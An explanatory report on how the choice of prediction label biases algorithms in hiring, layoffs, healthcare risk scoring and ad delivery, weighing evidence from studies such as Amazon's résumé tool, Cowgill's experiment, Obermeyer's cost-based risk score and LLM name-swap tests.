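### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon tried something similar with far more data. Dastin reported in October 2018 that a team in Edinburgh wanted software that could search the web for candidates worth recruiting. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés.

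By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources didn't name, and résumés that contained the word "women's". They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants have, such as writing particular kinds of code. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

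Amazon neutralised particular terms, but the sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Few people would think to delete the verbs, for example, even though they act as proxies. Executives eventually lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One source said a much weaker version was still used for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said a new team was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

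### How good is the evidence on Amazon?

This is probably the most famous example of biased hiring software, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from five people who spoke anonymously, only one of whom gave the detail about verbs. Dastin doesn't say how large the penalty on the word "women's" was, and no outsider has been able to test the models as Collier tested Franglen's program.

It's also unclear whether the tool affected anyone. Amazon said it "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both accounts could be true, depending on what "evaluate" means.

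Amazon had another reason for ending the project besides bias. The sources said the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that the technology was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. Retellings tend to omit this. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, attributes the decision entirely to discrimination that the programmers couldn't fix.

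The most important missing detail is the label, meaning what the models were learning to predict. Dastin says that most of the ten years of résumés came from men, but doesn't say what the label was. Goodman says that the team fed the software the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, while others assume that the label was whether Amazon had hired the applicant. Either is possible, and the explanation for the penalty depends on which is right.

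| What the models may have learned | Why "women's" could lower a score | Type of fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who got hired | Recruiters had rejected women who were as able as the men they hired | Label bias |
| Which résumés resemble those of past applicants or employees | Few of those résumés contained the word | Unrepresentative sample |
| Who was able, from fair ratings | The 50,000 terms missed a relevant qualification that was more common among men | Omitted-variable bias |

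Isley and colleagues suggest the last of these as an alternative to the conventional explanation, which blames biased hiring decisions.

A mostly male applicant pool doesn't by itself explain the penalty for the word "women's". Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants were men, and Amazon hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women. A résumé with the word "women's" would then have had the same 10% chance as any other, and a model that predicted hiring accurately would have given the word no weight. A male majority lowers women's scores directly only if the models scored résumés by their similarity to the others.

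Chance may also have contributed. A model for one job in one place has to weight 50,000 terms using a limited number of résumés, so some terms will match the label by coincidence. This might explain the near-random recommendations. It explains the gender bias less convincingly, since the word, the colleges and the verbs all shifted scores in the same direction, though the sources may have remembered only the examples that did.

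The Amazon story is decent evidence that a résumé model can pick up proxies for sex and that its developers can find them hard to remove, but it's poor evidence about where the bias came from. St George's is a better example of a program copying biased decisions, because the label is known in that case.

### The outcomes an employer never sees

To avoid the problem at St George's, an employer might train a model on how well its employees performed instead of on what recruiters thought of them. But the employer would have performance data only for the people it hired. This problem, known as selective labels, is especially severe in hiring because employers reject nearly all applicants.

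*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of the applicants and hired 0.6%. It had performance ratings for only a small number of those it hired.

These records allowed the same three kinds of label as Rambachan and Roth's hypothetical example: the recruiter's decision, the outcome with everyone who was rejected counted as a failure, or the outcome for selected people only. Li and colleagues used the third, predicting which interviewed applicants were hired, because using either of the others would confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

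Learning only from the applicants recruiters interviewed has risks. Suppose a model would select 50 theatre graduates for interviews, but recruiters interviewed only five of them. If recruiters picked those five for a strength not recorded in the data, the model will overestimate the other 45. If the five were typical, the model's estimate will be right on average but very uncertain.

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model is better than the recruiters. The comparison depends on cases where they disagree, but when a recruiter turned down someone the model would have chosen, there is no outcome to check. An employer can estimate the range in which the missing outcomes could fall, or it can interview some of the people its recruiters would have rejected.

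### Cowgill's experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a company that trained a model for software engineering hiring on the résumés of several hundred thousand past applicants. The model used more than a million variables for their education, work history, skills and choice of words. The label was whether the applicant had received a job offer, which is a naive choice because it counts everyone the recruiters turned away as a failure.

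The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer randomly assigned each of the 800, with equal probability, to get an interview automatically or go through the usual screening by a recruiter. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters interviewed about half of the applicants in the tails group and 30 percentage points more in the heads group, where most of the rest had withdrawn. The extra interviews went to applicants whom the model selected and a recruiter would have rejected. About 37% of these applicants received offers. These applicants were 14% more likely to get an offer than those whom both the model and the recruiters selected, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those who took the job also wrote and deleted more code per day.

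The model increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral, even though it had learned from decisions that disadvantaged such people. Cowgill argues that this happened because the recruiters were inconsistent. They usually rejected unconventional applicants but sometimes let one through, and the model could learn from those exceptions.

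In a simple version of his theory, a recruiter repeatedly has to choose between an applicant from a famous college and one from an ordinary college. The recruiter prefers famous colleges, even though 60% of the ordinary-college applicants would pass an interview, compared with 30% of the others. The records show a success for anyone who was interviewed and passed, and a failure for everyone else.

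Suppose the recruiter picks the ordinary-college applicant 40% of the time. The records then show success for 0.4 × 60% = 24% of ordinary-college applicants and 0.6 × 30% = 18% of famous-college applicants. A model trained on these records will always choose the ordinary-college applicant, which is the correct choice.

Now suppose the recruiter picks the ordinary-college applicant only 20% of the time. The figures become 12% and 24%, and the model never chooses an ordinary-college applicant, which is worse than the recruiter's 20%.

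In general, if the better group passes interviews with probability p₁, the other group with probability p₀, and the recruiter picks the better group with probability q, the model corrects the bias when

q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀.

Interviewers' bias also affects the model. If they wrongly fail a third of the ordinary-college applicants who deserve to pass, the 24% in the first example drops to 16%, which is below 18%, so the model again prefers famous colleges. If interviewers are biased enough, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will correct this preference.

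A close fit to past decisions can be a bad sign, because it may mean that the recruiters were so consistent that the records hold few exceptions. Franglen's program fitted the panel's decisions very closely, and it could not have improved on them in any case, because it was built to predict the panel's own grades.

Cowgill also points out that a model can penalise a group and still help it, if the recruiters it replaces penalise the group more. Even if Amazon's models marked down the word "women's" as Dastin's sources said, nobody has reported whether women would have fared better or worse with the models than with Amazon's recruiters.

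The random assignment makes this strong evidence, but on a narrow question. The experiment covered one job at one company in one location. It tested only applicants the model selected, so it can't show how many good applicants the model rejected. The 2020 paper is also an unfinished draft, with several comparisons still blank. Interviewers judged who succeeded in the interviews, so any bias they shared with earlier interviewers would have gone unnoticed.

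### Better predictions with less diversity

Li and colleagues found that a model can be much better than recruiters at finding people the company will hire and still exclude minority applicants.

They trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated whom each would have interviewed in 2018 and early 2019. The first was a standard prediction model, which picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

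score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B.

B is larger for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics are unusual in the training data. The idea is that the company learns something from interviewing them, even if some interviews are wasted. Both models kept learning from the results of their choices, where results existed.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with bonus |
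| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those interviewed who get hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The standard model roughly tripled the success rate of interviews and chose more women. But it more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 13% of all applicants. With the same data and the same label, a model designed to try unfamiliar applicants selected a much more diverse group.

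The hire rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the people they selected never had an interview. Li's team inferred the missing results from similar people who did. For example, if the company hired one of the five theatre graduates it interviewed, the team would assume it would have hired one in five of those it didn't interview.

That only works if recruiters weren't spotting something that the data lack. The team gives two reasons to think they weren't. First, the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the information in the data. Second, the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the strict ones should have chosen better applicants, but the applicants they chose were no more likely to be hired. Among interviewed applicants, the ones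 that recruiters tended to favour did no better than the rest, and possibly slightly worse.

This is fairly persuasive evidence about the recruiters at this company, but less persuasive evidence that the models found the best workers, because the label is still the company's own decision to hire someone. The researchers acknowledge that managers' biases may affect that decision, and they describe their results as a test of whether a model can improve the company's choices by the company's own standard. The small set of performance ratings and promotions gave similar results, but they call that evidence noisy.

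With the bonus, Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews was nearly twice their share of applications, but Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43%. Some of this shift would be temporary, because the bonus shrinks as the model learns about each type of applicant. If the new recruits turned out to be weaker, their groups' share of interviews would fall again.

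Other field experiments support the view that software can improve on human judgment. Avery and co-authors found that women were more likely to finish an application when they knew that AI would assess it, and that showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gender gap in their assessments. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, followed applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success much better than recruiters did. This method avoids the problem of selective labels because applicants whom one firm rejects usually find work at another, though other employers may share the first firm's prejudices.

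On this evidence, "biased data in, biased model out" is a bad rule for hiring. The models did well where recruiters were inconsistent or poor at judging applicants, and where interviews or later careers provided a separate check on the recruiters' judgment. St George's had no such check and no way to learn from its mistakes.

### Language models that screen résumés

Employers can now use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to judge résumés without supplying any records of their own. The model wasn't trained on the employer's past decisions, so it can't have copied them.

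Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including a lot of writing about who does which job. They then train it on judgements of its answers, to make it more helpful and to discourage answers that people find offensive or discriminatory. Either stage could bias how it treats a woman's résumé, and so could the employer's instructions and the wording of the job ad.

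In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a name-swapping test on 14 models, using about 6,000 real job postings. For each model, they made 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. They asked the model to answer in one word whether to invite each applicant to a phone screening.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, invited only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. It treated both applicants alike in the other 94% of pairs. The net gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of White applicants, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. The model also favoured men over women by 1.9 points.

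None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants, and none of the 12 tested for gender significantly favoured men. Nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the oldest model reproduced patterns in its training text, that later training overcorrected, and that developers have since improved that training. This fits the results, but they didn't compare any model before and after the later training, and they tested only one model from 2023. Size may also matter, since the largest gap in favour of Black applicants came from a small Llama model made by Meta, while a larger Llama model released four months later had almost no gap.

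Several other studies also found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research by Rozado that found this preference in nearly all of 22 models, across 70 professions. It adds that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but that the model recommended paying her less.

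The results on race are less consistent. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a large experiment from 2025 in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Gao's team reports the racial gap for men and women combined, so a preference for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men. The two experiments also used different models and instructions.

Tests that change only the name on a résumé can't show whether a model is biased in how it treats the rest of the résumé. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested 12 model versions and found that bias related to educational background remained a significant problem. A preference for certain universities could disadvantage a racial group even if the model ignored names. The preference could also be justified if graduates of those universities did the job better, but a language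 model used in this way has no record of anyone's job performance. An employer would have to collect that evidence itself, and would again run into the problem of selective labels.

Interest in these tests has grown with lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday*, over a vendor's screening software, and with New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools. A biased tool can still influence hiring when, as employers often reply, a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés with the help of simulated AI recommendations that favoured particular races. The participants followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time, as Norton (2026) reported in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Cowgill similarly found that professional recruiters agreed with 60% of the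 model's choices when they judged the applicants independently, and with 85% when they knew what the model had chosen.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

The same questions arise when employers choose whom to lay off. Reuters' *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026) reports that 26 people were suing Meta in July 2026 over its use of AI to select employees for layoffs. They claim that the tools were discriminatory and that Meta targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. No court has upheld these claims.

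If it did, a proxy label is one possible explanation. A company that wants to know how much each employee contributes might measure recorded activity, such as messages sent or code written. Someone who took three months of leave and worked at a normal pace for the rest of the year would have a total 25% below that of an equally productive colleague. This could happen without anyone intending to discriminate, and without the software having any record of who took leave. Dividing each total by days worked would remove most of the gap in this example, though perhaps not for someone who returned part-time or who had been slowed by illness before their leave.

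The plaintiffs have to show what Meta's tools measured and how managers used the results. Judge William Orrick declined to block the dismissals in July and said of the plaintiffs that "they were not in the rooms where it happened". The plaintiffs' arbitration agreements also send disputes to a confidential process, so any evidence about the tools may never become public.

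## Healthcare: medical cost used as a measure of need

Care management gives extra help to patients with complex illnesses. It is expensive, so hospitals can offer it to only a few patients and want to choose those it will help most. To identify them directly, a hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems usually assume instead that the sickest patients will benefit most, and use risk scores to find them.

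Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such score at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The tools are usually judged by how well they predict cost, which is the measure the Society of Actuaries used to compare the accuracy of ten of the most widely used ones. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is appealing because it summarizes a person's health needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and requires no data cleaning.

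The hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured under contracts that gave the hospital a financial stake in their costs. The hospital scored each patient every year.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The team compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for going onto the programme's list automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, and white patients had 3.8.

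Test results showed the same pattern. At any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, higher cholesterol and more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the previous few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier trials and long-term studies suggest that gaps this large are associated with differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

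When the team compared costs instead, the gap almost disappeared, and the score was well calibrated for cost. Among patients with the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results are possible because Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients. The average gap was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 between those with the same specific conditions. Black patients also had fewer hospital operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis.

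Simple averages would have hidden this bias. Black patients cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, and had slightly higher risk scores. But their costs were only 12% higher, while they had 58% more chronic conditions.

Obermeyer's team can't tell from the hospital's records why equally sick patients cost different amounts, so it points to other research. Poor patients, even when insured, may struggle to reach a clinic, take time off work or find child care, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Discrimination and mistrust of doctors may also contribute. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

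### How the score reflected race without using it

A typical Black patient had lower medical costs than an equally sick white patient, so an accurate prediction of cost was also lower for the Black patient. Leaving race out of the inputs could have helped only if none of the other inputs reflected this difference.

If the number of chronic conditions had been the model's only input, patients with the same number would have had the same score, and the Black patients among them would have gone on to cost about $1,801 less than the white patients. In fact, Black and white patients with equal scores had nearly the same costs, so the inputs must have somehow reflected the difference.

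The study doesn't show which inputs contributed to the bias. The previous year's costs and procedures are the most likely ones, because a patient who couldn't get appointments one year will often have the same trouble the next. A model can learn this pattern without inferring anyone's race.

### Three labels compared

To see how much the choice of label mattered, the team trained three new models, all without race as an input, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

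| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total cost with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The total-cost model found patients who accounted for more of the spending, but care management programmes can't reduce much of that spending. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. The chronic-conditions model was almost as good as the total-cost model at identifying patients with high avoidable costs, and the avoidable-cost model was better than either. So even a hospital that cared only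 about saving money had a reason to drop the total-cost label.

An algorithm is not better simply because a larger share of the patients it selects are Black. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, warn against judging medical algorithms by how often they select each group. Their example is a model that estimates lung cancer risk, with a recommended cutoff of 2% for offering a scan. In data from a national screening trial, 74% of Black participants and 62% of white participants were above the cutoff. To lower the Black rate to 62%, doctors would have to raise the cutoff for Black people to about 2.6%, and some people who could expect to benefit from a scan wouldn't get one.

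The better argument for the chronic-conditions label is that it selected sicker patients, who had 14.8% of all the active chronic conditions in the test data, compared with 10.5% for those selected by total cost.

### Where the 46.5% figure comes from

According to the study's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This change is much larger than the one in the table, and it comes from a simulation, not from training a new model.

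The simulation starts with the commercial score and a cutoff at the 97th percentile. It compares the number of chronic conditions of a white patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient has more, such as five to the white patient's three, they swap places. The simulation repeats this with the next pair until the white patient next in line to lose a place is as sick as the Black patient next in line to gain one.

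The swaps produce a higher figure than a new label would because they are based on patients' actual conditions, which a model can only predict. They also give the vacated places only to Black patients, whereas a ranking by health would also bring in white patients who were very ill but had cost little. The starting points differ too, since 17.7% comes from the commercial score and 14.1% from the team's own cost model.

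The 46.5% is therefore best read as a measure of how unequal patients' health was around the cutoff. A more realistic estimate of what a hospital could achieve by changing the label is 26.7%.

### What the doctors changed

Doctors could have corrected for errors in the score, since they knew their patients and the hospital asked them to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile. About 1.3% of the sample enrolled, and 19.2% of those patients were Black.

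For comparison, the team simulated filling the programme at random within each percentile of the score, keeping each percentile's actual enrolment rate. The simulated group was 18.3% Black, and the difference from 19.2% was well within the range of chance. When the team instead selected the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile, the group was 26.9% Black.

The enrolled patients weren't noticeably sicker than patients chosen at random either. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for the random group and 6.4% for the group chosen by predicted health.

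These figures may be unfair to the doctors, because the simulations ignored other factors that affected enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had lapsed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about doctors' judgement, but it shows that human review of the scores did little to fix the problem at this hospital.

### The manufacturer's new label

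The study didn't name the company behind the score, but Morse, executive editor of Healthcare Finance News, identified it as Optum. Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many other kinds of data to select patients. That may be true elsewhere, but at the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile was enough to put a patient on the list, and the doctors' extra information made little difference below that.

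The manufacturer was more cooperative in private, and when Obermeyer's team contacted it after finishing the analysis, it repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

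This is strong evidence that the cost label caused most of the gap, because nothing else about the model changed. It is weaker evidence that the new score was fair, because the new label partly measured health, so the score was bound to look better when the company checked it against chronic conditions. A harder test would be whether the combined label also shrank the gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar, which the paper does not report.

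### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has recorded. Someone who rarely sees a doctor can have diabetes for years without a diagnosis. In Obermeyer's data, Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 recorded conditions and white patients had 3.8. If Black patients also had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was wider, and a model trained on diagnoses would still rank them too low.

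The blood tests in the study can't settle this question. Doctors generally order tests only for patients who come to see them, so the results are again subject to the selective labels problem.

UK Biobank, a British research project, avoids the problem because it took blood from every volunteer who joined between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to test them. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the blood test results of 186,449 participants with their medical records. They found no record of the condition for 19% of people with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 32% of people with poor kidney function and 62% of people with anaemia. Five years later, doctors had recorded anaemia for only 31% of the people whose records had lacked it.

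Jeong's team then trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood tests, using the same inputs for both, and had each model pick the 10% of undiagnosed people most worth testing. The models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases, depending on the disease.

For diabetes, the whole shortfall was among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. The second model did this by recommending a test for 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, only about 3% of whom had blood sugar in the diabetic range.

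Bias in health records can run in an unexpected direction. Among people with anaemia, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of the condition when they joined, compared with 36% of white participants. People from the most deprived areas were also more likely to have a record than those from the least deprived. Differences in severity did not explain why doctors later recognised anaemia more often in these groups, and Jeong's team can't say what did.

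Even a blood test given to everyone may be a biased label. HbA1c, a test used to diagnose diabetes, may give higher results in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so some of the extra diabetes cases it finds in those groups may not be real.

UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, and British patients don't pay to see a doctor, so the numbers could be quite different in the United States. But the anaemia result is a good reason not to guess which groups a diagnosis label will disadvantage.

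Statistical checks on the recorded data can miss this kind of error. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposed a measure called AEq, based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEq differed sharply between Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but not when it was active chronic conditions. This supports the change of label, but a check that uses only recorded diagnoses can't detect unrecorded illnesses. Among low-risk patients, who probably include many of the undiagnosed, AEq differed between the groups whichever label the researchers used.

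### Need is different from benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness could pick the wrong patients for care management. Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Who Benefits Most* that a patient at high risk of a hospital stay may be on a course that no programme can change, while someone at moderate risk may respond well to early help.

Suppose the programme would cut one patient's chance of going into hospital from 60% to 58%, and another's from 30% to 15%. A risk score ranks the first patient higher, though the programme would help the second far more.

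Zaccagnino's team defines the benefit of a service p for patients with characteristics w as

τₚ(w) = E[Y⁽ᵖ⁾ − Y⁽⁰⁾ | W = w],

where Y⁽ᵖ⁾ is the patient's outcome with the service and Y⁽⁰⁾ is the outcome without it. Higher values of Y are better. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person, so any estimate depends on finding untreated patients who are truly comparable to the treated ones. That is hard when doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the data.

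The team argues that expected benefit is a better target and built a model that ranks patients by it, but has tested the model only on artificial data and on Italian health records with simulated treatments and outcomes. There is no evidence yet that the model would improve real patients' health.

A label based on benefit can also disadvantage a group. One lung cancer model ranks people by how many years of life screening would add. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy than white Americans, which researchers attribute to factors such as income and where people live. Coots and colleagues describe the concern that the model will therefore predict less benefit for Black people from the same scan. If those predictions are accurate, the disparity is historical bias, which better measurement won't remove.

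### Using patients' own reports of pain

Costs and diagnoses both depend on what the healthcare system did for a patient. Two researchers from the cost study later worked on a model whose label came from patients themselves.

Researchers used the model to study why Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Or the standard grading system, developed decades ago in white British populations, might miss some of the damage.

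The researchers had X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 people in a US study of knee osteoarthritis. They trained a neural network on about 25,000 of the X-rays to predict each patient's reported pain, then tested it on patients who weren't in the training data.

On a standard pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%. The network used the same kind of X-ray as the radiologists, so at least some of the pain that the grade didn't explain had a visible cause in the knee.

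The researchers checked whether the network had merely recognised which X-rays belonged to Black patients and predicted more pain for them, which would have invalidated this conclusion. The network's scores still predicted pain better than the standard grade within each racial group.

The make-up of the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained only about half as much of the racial gap as networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. The new label had to be combined with records of the people whose pain the old grades had missed.

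Surgeons tend to operate on patients whose X-rays look worse. In a simulation, judging severity by the network's score instead raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for a replacement from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that the additional operations would help. The network's predictions were also rough, explaining 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it used.

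For a care management programme, a label based on patients' reports would have a clear advantage over a count of diagnoses, because people can describe their symptoms before a doctor has explained them. But the hospital would have to survey a broad sample of patients, including those who rarely come in, and people may rate the same symptoms differently.

### Cost-based scores since 2019

Other companies that sell risk scores responded quickly to the study. In 2020, the consulting firm Milliman tested its own scores for racial bias using measures similar to the study's. It pointed out that its models don't use past cost as an input and make little use of procedure codes. This design may block one way that poor access to care lowers a patient's score, but it wouldn't fix a biased label.

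Arcadia, a healthcare data company, said its score combined a prediction of total cost with predictions of avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. Obermeyer's experiment suggests that adding these predictions should reduce bias, since the avoidable-cost model selected more Black patients than the total-cost model did. The size of the reduction would depend on the weight given to total cost.

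Obermeyer's team hoped the manufacturer would include an improved label in a later version of its product, but there seems to be no public account of whether it did. Obermeyer (2024) said in written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He added that developers often describe predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

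Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes such as Medicare use their buying power to change this. Developers would have to state exactly what their algorithm predicts, and its accuracy would be tested on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company that runs such checks as a free public service, with charitable funding.

Medicare uses predicted spending to set its payments to private health plans. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a comparison of predicted and actual spending by racial and ethnic group, and two alternative formulas designed to meet fairer spending targets. Cost is a more natural label here than in care management, because the payments are meant to cover the plans' costs. But if plans have spent too little on a group in the past, an accurate forecast will keep payments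 for that group low.

Researchers are still building models that rank patients by cost. *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026) describes one that uses patients' medical histories to predict, among other outcomes, the cost of their cardiovascular care. The paper compares the model's ranking with a ranking by body mass index, which doctors often use to decide who should get the new weight-loss drugs. The quarter of patients the model ranked highest accounted for 39.3% of the costs, while the quarter with the highest body mass index accounted for 22.7%.

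That is an improvement for an insurer forecasting its bills. But if the ranking is used to judge who needs a drug, it could have the same flaw as the score in Obermeyer's study, because a person with untreated heart disease may have very low medical costs.

Hospitals may increasingly have to look for such flaws themselves, because the US government is narrowing its requirements for healthcare AI. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors and to audit tools for equity before buying them. Runquist also notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

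## Advertising: predicted clicks and the price of reaching people

The résumé tools and the healthcare score each ranked people for a single opportunity, whereas Facebook chooses which of many ads to show a person whenever they open the site. Its models learn from clicks and other recorded responses, so if mostly men have clicked on ads for certain jobs, it may keep showing such ads mostly to men. Price could also explain a lopsided audience, because advertisers compete for people's attention and some people cost more to reach than others.

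### Targeting and delivery

Targeting means choosing the audience for an ad. The advertiser can select people by criteria such as location or interests, or upload a list of the people it wants to reach.

Ad targeting gives a prejudiced advertiser an easy way to discriminate. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US news organisation, bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". US law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook later stopped advertisers in these three areas from targeting people by age, sex or zip code.

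Most ads reach only part of their eligible audience before the budget runs out. Ad delivery can therefore produce skew, meaning that the people who saw an ad differ in make-up from those eligible to see it, even if the advertiser targeted everyone.

Facebook argued in one lawsuit that its advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where, how and when their ads appeared. Ali and colleagues call this misleading. They add that restricting how advertisers target ads may make delivery matter more, because a broader audience gives the platform more people to choose from.

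### How an ad auction works

In Facebook's auction for each free ad slot, the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take that action, and ad quality is a score for how useful or interesting the ad seems. Facebook has named these factors but hasn't explained in detail how it calculates them.

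Suppose a builder and a nursery both advertise jobs. Each bids $2 per click, and ad quality adds one cent to each ad's total value. The percentages in the table are predicted click rates.

| User | Builder's ad | Nursery's ad | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel | 3% × $2 + $0.01 = $0.07 | 1% × $2 + $0.01 = $0.03 | Builder |
| Maria | 1% × $2 + $0.01 = $0.03 | 3% × $2 + $0.01 = $0.07 | Nursery |

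Both employers targeted both people and made the same bids, but Daniel sees only the building job and Maria only the nursery job.

The size of the lead doesn't matter, because the winner gets the whole slot. If the predictions for Daniel were 2.1% and 2.0%, he would still see the builder's ad. In real auctions the split is less clear-cut, because predictions vary from person to person and many other ads compete.

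A click is a proxy label for interest in the job. A woman who would enjoy building work but has never considered it may not click on an ad for it, and a model that predicts this correctly will give her fewer chances to consider such work.

### Early evidence without a cause

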